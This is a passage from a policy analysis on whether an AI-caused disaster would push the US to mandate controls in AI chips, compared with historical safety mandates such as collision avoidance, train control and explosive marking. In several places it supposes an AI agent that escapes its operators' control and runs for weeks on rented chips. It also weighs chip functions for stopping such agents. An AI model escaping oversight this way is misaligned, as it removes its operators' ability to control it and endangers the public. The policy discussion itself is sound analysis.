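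Committee politics may also help these proposals. If an AI agent caused a disaster in the United States, the Senate Commerce Committee would be a natural place for hearings, and both of its leaders would already have plans for regulating models. Cruz chairs the committee, and Maria Cantwell, whose plan appears in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), is its senior Democrat. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, went through the House Foreign Affairs Committee and needed the support of the Senate Banking chairman.

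Compulsory model testing would also avoid the main practical problem with a chip mandate, that the control might not be ready. Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for seeing models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and suggests that Congress might consider requiring tests before release. After an incident, Congress could keep much of this arrangement and make participation compulsory. The tests would still need to be good enough to catch dangerous models, but a legislature in a hurry might require them before knowing whether they are.

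Federal action could slow the states down, however. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. An earlier House draft, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it also called for audits of leading developers twice a year and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would also set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If an incident happened while Congress had frozen state laws, New York and California could not respond by quickly amending theirs. New rules would then depend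 on Congress, which has so far been much slower than the states.

### Developers that the laws miss

A careful attacker could avoid most of these rules by using a model from a small developer, a foreign one or an open-weight model that someone had modified. In California and New York, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but only large developers can be fined. Someone who cheaply retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards is not a frontier developer under these states' laws, because the legal definition covers only those who have used a huge amount of computing. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

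The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so it could apply to a large Chinese developer whose service New Yorkers use. Making that developer pay a fine would be harder.

Supporters of model-level rules can reply that most of the harm may come through the large closed services. Reuters, as cited by Stan, named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, and a dangerous new ability will probably appear first in models like theirs. Those services also have huge numbers of users, including careless criminals and ordinary customers whose agents go wrong. This reply seems right for accidents and for attacks that need the best models. It is less convincing for a patient attacker who wants to leave no logs, especially in a biological attack, where an older open-weight model might give enough help.

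Even then, legislators would not necessarily respond to the gaps by mandating controls in chips. They could extend the fines to smaller developers by deleting one word, or restrict American companies' release of powerful open-weight models. If the model were Chinese, they could ban its use. Representative Josh Gottheimer has already introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which Mills says would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese open-weight models on government systems. The act would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded such a model, but members of Congress could vote for it within days of an attack and tell constituents they had acted.

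## The case that an incident would lead to neither

A government can respond forcefully to an AI disaster without regulating AI. After a biological attack, Congress could make every company that sells synthetic DNA check its orders. After a cyberattack, it could order hospitals to fix their software faster, while prosecutors charged whoever launched the attack. None of these measures would regulate models or chips. A government could also do very little, because attention moves on or nobody can agree on what went wrong.

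### Acting where the harm happens

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to act on it, for example by obtaining DNA or breaking into a network. Rules on such actions work regardless of which model the attacker used or where its chips were. They also work against attackers who used no AI, so officials don't have to establish AI's role before adopting them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained within its control. They argue that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and an email provider that scans for suspicious patterns has a better chance of telling which. They are sceptical of "nonproliferation",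 which they define to include licensing, bans on open-weight models and export controls on hardware.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central to a broad portfolio of defences. This is a recommendation, and if governments have neglected resilience so far, they might neglect it after an incident too. But Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". AI companies have an interest in governments responding this way, since it doesn't restrict their products.

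### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The best evidence for this forecast comes from DNA synthesis. Laboratories routinely order DNA made to a specified sequence. In synthesis screening, the manufacturer checks who the customer is and compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint because a digital sequence becomes physical material there. They count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022, and explain the acceleration using Kingdon's three streams (problems, policies and politics).

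The White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

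The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. These must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The US government has therefore already decided to require a limit on use inside a machine. An equivalent limit would be much harder to build into AI chips, because a screener can compare a DNA sequence with a list of dangerous ones, but a chip does much the same arithmetic whether the model's output describes a pathogen or a recipe.

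Privately funded laboratories fall outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the private market:

- **S. 3741**, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would cover all companies selling synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It would also set up audits and tests in which experts try to get dangerous orders through.
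- **H.R. 10197** went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on 31 August, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and is aiming for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January. In June, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter carried by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. The European Union is also considering a mandate, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue.

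Cotton also introduced the Chip Security Act. If a biological attack happened next year, he could propose a DNA bill or a chip bill, and the DNA bill would be much easier to connect to the attack. It would probably meet less resistance too. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market, because those that screen carefully have had to compete with firms that don't, but the semiconductor industry's trade association has opposed chip-tracking mandates.

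Governments may not adopt an obvious fix, as the history of nucleic acid screening shows. Researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically in 2002, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as "a progression of reactive steps". Private laboratories still have no federal duty to buy from companies that screen, and the November policy came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. An attack would presumably make the government act faster.

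Screening could also fail. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Mehta and Hopkins add that AI tools make it easier to design sequences not on any screening list. If an attacker got DNA past a mandatory screening system, politicians could no longer present screening as the solution, and rules on models or chips would look more attractive. A chip mandate may therefore be more likely after a second biological attack than after the first.

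### Cyberattacks and runaway agents

Governments have similar options after a cyberattack. A bipartisan bill would direct CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to strengthen the defences of biotechnology companies (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). Lawmakers could write a similar bill for water companies or hospitals. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) set out an agenda for making American critical infrastructure more resilient, because they think AI is being adopted there faster than its risks can be guarded against.

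Prosecutors would not need a new law. In *AI regulation*, Neely (2026) argues that existing law on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure already covers the harms that AI agents have caused so far, and that governments should enforce it before writing new laws.

This approach is less convincing for an agent that escapes its operators' control. There may be no criminal to convict, and officials would have no obvious target to protect if the agent could attack almost anything. They would have more reason to look at the developer or the machines running the agent. But some politicians would still leave the matter to the courts. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but complains that some people on the libertarian right use liability as an argument against regulation. A new liability statute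 would be a rule on developers, but suing them under existing negligence law would not require a new rule.

### The debate over warning shots

Writers on AI safety use the term *warning shot* for a harmful or alarming event that could persuade society to act before something worse happens. They have argued for years about whether such events would lead to action, mostly by comparing AI with COVID-19.

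In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the response to the COVID-19 pandemic to judge how governments would respond to an AI incident. Critics had long wanted to ban the riskiest gain-of-function experiments, which can make viruses more lethal or contagious. Soares reasoned that a ban should have been easy after a pandemic that killed millions, since few people had a stake in the research. Yet by his account, the campaign for better biological policy had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that if governments could not manage this easier case, nobody should expect them to manage the harder case of AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it.

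lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, had already rejected the comparison. People generally regard a pandemic as a natural disaster, lc argued, while an AI disaster would give them a company to blame. If the media could pin millions of deaths on one laboratory, lc expected something close to a shutdown of AI research.

Soares's test now looks less one-sided than it did in 2022. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the White House released a policy restricting dangerous gain-of-function research on 28 July 2026. It came from the same executive order as the new DNA screening policy. This shows that policymakers can return to a problem long after a crisis, but the policy took over six years, which is a very long time in AI, and it applies to only one government.

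lc's argument depends on people agreeing whom to blame. Even if they did, it would support a crackdown on companies more than a chip mandate. When a commenter asked how a government could restrict AI without banning clusters of GPUs (the type of chip most AI companies use), lc compared the result to the approvals that biotechnology companies need, and agreed that it meant restricting certain kinds of organisation, not GPUs.

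*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post whose writers want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, gives more specific reasons for doubt. An effective warning shot would have to be sudden and unexpected, people would have to connect it with AI, and it would have to turn them against further AI development. According to the post, a pandemic would probably not meet the last two conditions. Its origin might remain disputed, and doctors would probably be using AI to fight it, so it could become a reason to build more AI. A cyberattack might also increase demand for AI for defence, and if it came from a foreign government, the public would direct its anger at that government.

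People can also disagree about whether an event was a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who said of a misbehaving Microsoft chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may be alarmed by behavior that another considers an easily patched bug. This is a good explanation of why small incidents lead to so little. The developer fixes the fault or retires the model, and the next incident involves a different model, so nobody has to admit that there is a pattern. An incident that killed thousands of people would be much harder to dismiss as a minor bug.

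The sceptics are also considering a stronger response than a chip mandate. Soares asks whether a disaster would get governments to handle the most advanced AI sensibly. A law requiring location checks in chips would fall far short of that, so Congress could pass one even if he is right about warning shots.

One of the sceptics' examples supports the case for a mandate. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts a weak or counterproductive response to most shocks. But it notes that American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so, though Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. It suggests that politicians who had prepared could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than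 people. Politicians who could pass a ban this way could presumably also pass a tracking requirement.

Others think governments could act without a catastrophe. *Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that advanced AI threatens politicians' own lives, so they will treat it like a possible war once they understand this. A commenter replied that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional and rarely change because of an abstract prediction. Legislatures usually seem to behave more as the commenter describes, although the Chip Security Act has made substantial progress without an AI disaster.

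### Laws written in a hurry

Even people who expect a strong response worry that it would be a bad one. lc predicted the equivalent of new airport security and "a war in the wrong country", along with more money and power for the intelligence agencies. A commenter on the same post feared that rules that made sense to Congress would accidentally outlaw some of the most promising safety work.

Neely relays a similar argument from the technology writer Steven Sinofsky about encryption, which governments repeatedly tried to control with measures that were themselves open to abuse. Neely concludes that rules written before people agree on how a technology fails tend to lock in the wrong fix and are very hard to remove.

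Some supporters of strict AI regulation would probably oppose a hurried chip mandate, which would divide the groups most likely to demand one. Officials who could remotely stop a dangerous AI agent could use the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to shut down thousands of machines at once. A design mistake would also be harder to undo than a bad testing rule, because repealing the mandate would not remove a faulty circuit from chips already in use.

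Legislators might respond by commissioning a study. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding in advance how to respond to an incident, so that panic has less influence. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much stronger action would require better evidence of imminent danger and enough knowledge of it to write effective rules. An incident could supply the evidence overnight, but investigators might need months to work out how chips should address the danger, and Congress might have turned to other issues by then.

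### Why a huge death toll would not settle the question

An AI disaster that killed 100,000 people would probably disrupt ordinary politics enough to make the government act, but it is much less clear that the government would choose to control chips. The LessWrong post puts COVID-19's toll at between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, and governments fought the disease on an enormous scale, with lockdowns and vaccines. But a commenter on Soares's post recalled that Congress removed $30 billion in funding to prepare for future pandemics from President Biden's main spending bill.

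The chance of a chip mandate is the chance that a government passes a major law multiplied by the chance that such a law covers chips. Suppose a higher death toll raises the chance of a major law from 30 to 95 percent, while the chance that it covers chips stays at 10 percent. The chance of a mandate then more than triples, from 3 to 9.5 percent, but is still low.

The second number might rise too, because a government can choose more than one response. After a terrible enough disaster, Congress could pass a large package with rules on DNA, models and chips. Someone would still have to explain why chips belonged in it, which would be difficult if the attacker had got advice from a chatbot over a few evenings, but easy if an agent had run for weeks on rented chips that officials could not find, even if far fewer people had died.

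## What past disasters suggest about technical mandates

After crashes, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, and required many American trains to brake automatically if the engineer misses a red signal. But a list of successes like these is a poor guide to what follows a disaster, because it leaves out failed proposals for technical controls.

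A fairer sample includes any major disaster after which officials or legislators seriously proposed building a control into equipment or materials, whether or not the proposal was adopted. Five such disasters are the Cerritos air collision (1986), the Lockerbie bombing (1988), the Oklahoma City bombing (1995), the Chatsworth rail crash (2008) and the San Bernardino shooting (2015). A technical mandate followed Cerritos, Lockerbie and Chatsworth, but not Oklahoma City or San Bernardino.

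Even this sample is biased towards mandates, because it leaves out disasters after which nobody pushed hard for a technical control. After the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, Congress mainly tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens. We can't estimate the odds of a chip mandate from five cases, four of them American. They are more useful for explaining why some proposals succeeded and others didn't.

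### Cerritos and collision-avoidance equipment

On 31 August 1986, a small private plane strayed into controlled airspace near Los Angeles and collided with an Aeromexico airliner over the suburb of Cerritos. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft and 15 on the ground, according to the Federal Aviation Administration. A similar collision over San Diego in 1978 had killed 144.

Engineers had been working on preventing midair collisions for 30 years. *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the first concerted effort to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Several early designs worked only if every aircraft carried the same special equipment. In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which relies on the radio transponders that most aircraft already had.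 The version for airliners queries nearby transponders, calculates whether another plane is dangerously close and tells the pilot to climb or descend, typically less than 25 seconds before a possible collision. Before the Cerritos collision, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, had urged the FAA to require the system once it was available.

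On 30 December 1987, 16 months after the collision, Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make airlines fit collision-avoidance equipment to all passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats within four years. Most of the objections were about timing. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the rule that carried out the law, records that half of the 70 commenters were worried about the phase-in period. Most of the foreign commenters also objected to the United States acting before there was an international standard. The FAA replied that the law did not allow later dates.

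The equipment was less ready than the deadline implied. When the Office of Technology Assessment reported in February 1989, no more than two airliners with the current system had ever flown at the same time. To meet the deadline, airlines would have had to take about half their fleets out of service for at least a few days, and some planned to put off other maintenance. Congress responded with *Public Law 101-236* (1989), which allowed a delay of up to two years. The Federal Aviation Administration used the full two years. Its *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) moved the final date to 30 December 1993, with interim targets of 20 and 50 percent for large American airlines. The process took more than seven years from the collision, but the deadline seems to have helped. At a 1989 workshop, a Northwest Airlines representative said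 the industry owed Congress thanks for setting it.

The law also put a duty on private pilots, who had less to gain. TCAS can advise a pilot to climb or descend only if the other aircraft reports its altitude, so the FAA required private pilots to carry altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports. *Landmark Accidents*, published by AOPA, an association of private pilots, says the Cerritos collision changed the equipment requirements for most aircraft. These transponders are probably aviation's closest equivalent to location verification for chips, since they respond to outside queries with information about where the aircraft is.

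### Chatsworth and automatic braking

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran head-on into a freight train at Chatsworth, also near Los Angeles. The crash killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). Investigators believe the engineer missed a red signal while texting. Positive train control would have stopped the train. It sends equipment in the locomotive speed limits and permission to proceed, and the equipment applies the brakes if the engineer ignores them.

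President George W. Bush signed a law requiring the system on 16 October, 34 days after the Chatsworth crash, but most of the work had been done before the crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) dates Congress's interest in automatic train control to 1906 and the NTSB's first recommendation on it to 1970. A 2005 collision in South Carolina that released chlorine gas and killed nine people had helped prompt new bills. Peterman's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (2008), written days after the Chatsworth crash, shows that both chambers had already passed a mandate. The House had voted 377 to 38 in October 2007 for a deadline at the end of 2014, and the Senate had agreed unanimously in August 2008 on the end of 2018.

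The crash therefore sped up a mandate that Congress already wanted. It may also have made the law stricter, because the final deadline, the end of 2015, was much closer to the House's date than to the Senate's later one.

The best argument against the mandate was its cost. An advisory committee had estimated that train control would cost the largest freight railroads $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years and save $500 million to $850 million by preventing accidents. The railroad regulator had concluded that it could not justify a requirement on safety benefits alone, and the Bush administration had opposed the House's mandate. In 2009 the regulator estimated that the system would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would bring $90 million a year in safety benefits. Collisions and derailments also cause few railway deaths. In the ten years to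 February 2016, 95 percent of the people who died were trespassing on the tracks or were hit at level crossings, where the system does not help.

Congress passed the mandate anyway, and the railroads missed the deadline. They had trouble getting radio spectrum in cities, testing the many components and making different companies' systems work together. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a 50-mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. The NTSB said train control would have prevented this crash too. Five months later Congress extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles, more than 12 years after Chatsworth.

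### Lockerbie and plastic explosives

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The bombers used plastic explosive, which is hard to detect because it gives off almost no vapour. The remedy was to have manufacturers mix in a small amount of a chemical that evaporates more readily, which dogs and machines could detect.

Diplomats took this up quickly, according to a profile of the resulting treaty by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2010). Within two months of the bombing, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, called for faster research on detecting explosives. The UN Security Council backed an international marking scheme in June 1989, and a conference in Montreal adopted the treaty by consensus on 1 March 1991.

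ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) requires each member country to ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives and their movement across its borders. It did not take effect until June 1998 because 35 countries had to ratify it first, including at least five that made such explosives. Its members later dropped one of the four approved marking chemicals and raised the minimum concentration of another from 0.1 to 1 percent, so the original standard was presumably too weak.

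The treaty is especially relevant to chips because it dealt with existing stocks. Civilian owners had three years to use up, mark or destroy their old explosives. Armed forces and police had 15 years, and they could keep unmarked explosives already built into shells, bombs and other weapons. For the first members, the last deadline fell in 2013, nearly 25 years after Lockerbie. These concessions probably made the treaty much easier to accept, since armed forces are major users of plastic explosives and could otherwise have been powerful opponents.

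### Oklahoma City, taggants and fertiliser

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made mostly of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, killing 168 people. Afterwards, a proposal to put *identification taggants* in explosives returned. *Taggants And Gun Powders* (1999), by the National Rifle Association, which opposed taggants, describes them as microscopic colour-coded particles. Investigators would collect the particles after a bombing, read the code and follow sales records from the manufacturer to the last legal buyer.

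The idea of putting taggants in explosives was about 20 years old by then. Manufacturers had added them to 6.4 million pounds of explosives in a government trial between 1977 and 1980, according to the National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use*. Switzerland began requiring taggants in 1980, though experts disagree about how useful they have been. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) examined a proposal to require them in American commercial explosives and gunpowder. Congress then told the federal bureau that regulates explosives to stop looking for ways to trace gunpowder, according to an opinion column, West Hawaii Today's *Give 'bomb control' a chance* (2013).

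Opposition to taggants came largely from gun owners. Many of them load their own ammunition with black or smokeless powder, which bomb-makers also use, and the NRA argued that these additives would make the powder unsafe. Salon (1996) reported that the NRA had led the opposition for nearly 20 years and had lobbied against even studying taggants in these powders.

In April 1996 Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which ordered a study of taggants but did not require their use. The act excluded black and smokeless powder from the study. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), which covered the other explosives, notes that these powders were among the materials criminals used most. It recommends a flexible approach to any taggant requirement. A separate National Research Council study, *Black and Smokeless Powders*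 (1998), examined the powders, but no mandate followed. Members of Congress discussed taggants again after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 but did not require them.

The facts of the Oklahoma City bombing did not help the argument for requiring taggants, which are tracer particles added to explosives. A police officer stopped Timothy McVeigh for a missing number plate about 90 minutes after the explosion, and investigators traced the truck that carried the bomb through a number on its axle. The police found him without taggants, though taggants might have helped in another case.

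Congress never imposed a technical mandate on the fertiliser either, although in the 1996 Act it asked for a study of additives that would stop common chemicals from exploding. In December 2007, more than 12 years after the bombing, it passed a law under which buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate would have to register and sellers would have to keep records. The Department of Homeland Security proposed detailed rules in 2011 and had still not completed them a decade later. This is discouraging for advocates of a chip mandate, because registering buyers is much simpler than changing a product.

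The 1996 Act did include one technical mandate. It banned the manufacture of plastic explosives in the United States without a detection chemical, making it a crime, as required by the Lockerbie treaty, which President Clinton had sent to the Senate in 1993. So after a fertiliser bomb, Congress mandated marking that governments had already agreed on, for a different explosive, and required only a study of the more contested proposal. Lawmakers did much the same when they took up the Chip Security Act after the Nvidia scandal.

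### San Bernardino and encrypted phones

On 2 December 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people at a county event in San Bernardino, California, then died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it, because the phone limited passcode attempts and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections from that phone.

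Apple refused, arguing that such software would make its other customers less secure. It told the court that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write it, so the main obstacle was not technical. Other technology companies supported Apple, as did many cryptographers, who had long warned that criminals and foreign spies would find any backdoor built for the police. In a Pew Research Center poll, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent said it should not.

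The government dropped the case on 28 March after an outside party helped the FBI get into the phone. Two weeks later Senators Richard Burr, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have made companies provide readable data when a court ordered it. They led the Senate Intelligence Committee but never formally introduced the bill. This outcome may have had more to do with American politics than with encryption, since Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets officials order companies to build some new means of access.

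In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephone manufacturers use the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but let the government decrypt them with a court order. Two federal agencies would each hold half of each chip's unique key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Using the chip was voluntary, few customers wanted it, and the administration eventually dropped the proposal. The Clipper chip is a closer precedent for chips that enforce limits on use than any equipment in aircraft or trains, because the buyer would have paid for hardware that served someone else's purposes.

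### How the cases compare

The two proposals that followed Oklahoma City have separate rows in the table. The last column shows the time from the disaster until the requirement was fully in force or, for Lockerbie, until the treaty took effect.

| Disaster and proposal | Deaths | Earlier proposals | State of the technology | Main opposition | Legal act | Time until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
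| Cerritos (1986): collision avoidance | 82 | Development since 1956; NTSB recommendation | In trials on a few airliners | Airlines and foreign governments, mostly over timing | US law, 1987 | 7.3 years |
| Lockerbie (1988): marked plastic explosives | 270 | American debate on detection additives in the 1970s | Simple additive, later strengthened | No country forced a vote | Treaty, 1991 | 9.5 years, with up to 15 more for military stocks |
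| Oklahoma City (1995): taggants | 168 | American trial, 1977–80 | In use in Switzerland | NRA | US law ordering a study, 1996 | Never |
| Oklahoma City (1995): ammonium nitrate | 168 | Limits in Northern Ireland from the 1970s | Additives uncertain; registration needed nothing new | Fertiliser industry, over additives | US law on sales, 2007 | Rule unfinished a decade after it was proposed |
| Chatsworth (2008): train control | 25 | NTSB recommendations since 1970; bills through both chambers | Pilot projects | Bush administration, over cost | US law, 2008 | 12.3 years |
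| San Bernardino (2015): access to phones | 14 | Clipper chip, 1993 | A few weeks' work for Apple | Technology companies and cryptographers | Draft bill, 2016 | Never |

The number of deaths does not explain which disasters led to mandates. The Chatsworth train crash killed far fewer people than the Oklahoma City bombing, yet it led to a mandate that cost billions of dollars. Whether the technology was ready does not seem to matter much either. Taggants were already in Swiss explosives and Apple could have written its software within a month, while train control needed another 12 years of work. An estimate of the chance of a chip mandate is therefore probably too low if it assumes the control must be finished first. Congress can require something that barely works and give industry a deadline, although people remain unprotected until industry meets it.

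The kind of opposition seems to matter more. Airlines complained about the schedule, and the case against train control was mostly about money. Legislators can deal with such objections by moving a deadline or offering loans. Apple and the NRA objected to what the control would do, and a later deadline would not have satisfied them. Congress can address most of the semiconductor industry's complaints about the cost and feasibility of chip tracking by allowing more time, but some foreign customers may object to any feature that reports to the US government.

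A mandate is also more likely if the device would clearly have prevented the disaster. The NTSB could say that train control would have prevented the Chatsworth crash, and it had been recommending such systems for decades. No official investigator has a comparable history of recommending chip controls. Taggants and access to phones would mainly have helped investigators after people had died, and in both cases the investigators got what they needed another way. If investigators could identify the person behind an attack from an AI company's own logs, politicians would have less reason to demand that chips keep records too.

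All three successful mandates also came from a new statute or a treaty. Regulators can try to stretch an old law instead, but they may lose in court, as happened with the federal ban on bump stocks.

### What Birkland found

These cases could be unusual. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents more systematically, using congressional testimony and news coverage to measure how much attention each event drew and what people said about it.

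Large disasters often drew attention, but the policy response depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use that attention. Scientists and engineers came to hearings on earthquakes with proposals for making buildings safer. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group pressed for prevention, so Congress talked more about relief. If this holds for AI, the researchers who work on chip controls could have a lot of influence despite their small number. They would be competing for attention with people who have spent years on model testing, cybersecurity and DNA screening.

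Oil spills are the most encouraging example for supporters of a mandate. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been arguing for well over a decade about who should pay for spills. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 settled much of that argument. It also required new tankers to have double hulls and gave owners of older ones until as late as 2015 to comply. Here, too, a disaster ended a deadlock over existing proposals, and the old equipment took decades to phase out.

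An accident can leave the two sides of a debate as far apart as before. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents of nuclear power took the accident as proof that the technology was unsafe, while supporters pointed out that the reactor's containment had held. An AI incident could easily divide people in the same way. People who already wanted chip controls would see a disaster that the controls might have stopped, while opponents would see a failure by one developer.

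Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) looks more closely at whether governments learn from disasters, with aviation security as one of its main subjects. The Lockerbie bombing and later attacks led to commissions, new laws and renewed discussion of many old ideas, but agencies often carried out the resulting plans slowly or incompletely. Train control and the ammonium nitrate rule fit this pattern. However, Birkland studies attention and policy change in general and does not estimate how often a disaster leads to a control inside a product.

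### What carries over to chips

The clearest lesson for chips is that a disaster is more likely to push through a mandate already under way than to start a new one. Both chambers had passed the bill before the Chatsworth crash, and the FAA had committed to one collision avoidance system before the Cerritos crash. Location checks for exported chips are approaching this stage. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, an incident could plausibly lead it to shorten the deadlines or stop accepting audits in place of checks on the chip. Limits on what a chip may do are at roughly the stage collision avoidance had reached in the early 1970s, when regulators were still comparing designs.

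Legislators would not need to understand the engineering. The rail law defined positive train control by what it had to prevent, such as collisions and derailments from excessive speed, and let the railroads choose how to prevent it. Congress could define a chip control just as loosely, as the Chip Security Act would, but companies would then look for the cheapest way to comply. Once regulators began writing the rail rules, it became clear that railroads could avoid installing train control on some lines by rerouting toxic cargo.

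Chip controls could also take effect faster than the equipment mandated in these cases did. Airlines had to take aircraft out of service to install TCAS, and dozens of railroads had to make their systems work together. A location check delivered as firmware would require neither, and data centres replace chips much more often than railroads replace locomotives. For controls that need new silicon, the treaty on plastic explosives suggests that governments would give generous exemptions to owners of old chips, especially armed forces.

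Chip controls differ most from past safety mandates in who benefits. An airline that buys collision-avoidance equipment protects its own passengers and aircraft, and a railroad that installs train control avoids wrecks and lawsuits. Both may resent the cost, but they want the equipment to work. Controls that report a chip's location to a foreign government, or stop it from running without that government's permission, may only make the chip less useful to its buyer.

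Even people who benefit from a safety device sometimes turn it off. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2016 collision in Germany to which a commuter train's control system probably contributed, because it had been turned off so the train could make up time. A chip smuggler would have a much stronger motive to disable a control, and Blaze's work on the Clipper chip shows that users can defeat one built into hardware.

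However, some chip controls could benefit the buyer. For example, a data centre might use a secure function in its chips to stop an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control. If the data centre decided when to use the function, this would be much like train control, since the company would be protecting its own machines and customers from an expensive accident. A function that a government agency could trigger over the company's objections would be closer to the Clipper chip. A mandate after a loss-of-control incident would therefore probably meet less resistance if Congress let data centres decide when to use the function, though regulators would then have to trust them to use it.

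Congress has occasionally imposed a built-in control that mainly served the government. In 1994, the year after it announced the Clipper chip, the Clinton administration persuaded Congress to require telephone companies to design their networks so that police could carry out wiretaps. No single disaster prompted the law. It applied to fairly few companies, all of them regulated, authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment, and left companies free to offer encryption they could not break themselves. A chip mandate could easily copy the first two features, because there are few chip designers and the government could pay for retrofits. The encryption exemption would be harder to copy, because exempting chips that their owners had locked against outside control would leave out many of the chips regulators most wanted to reach.

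## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

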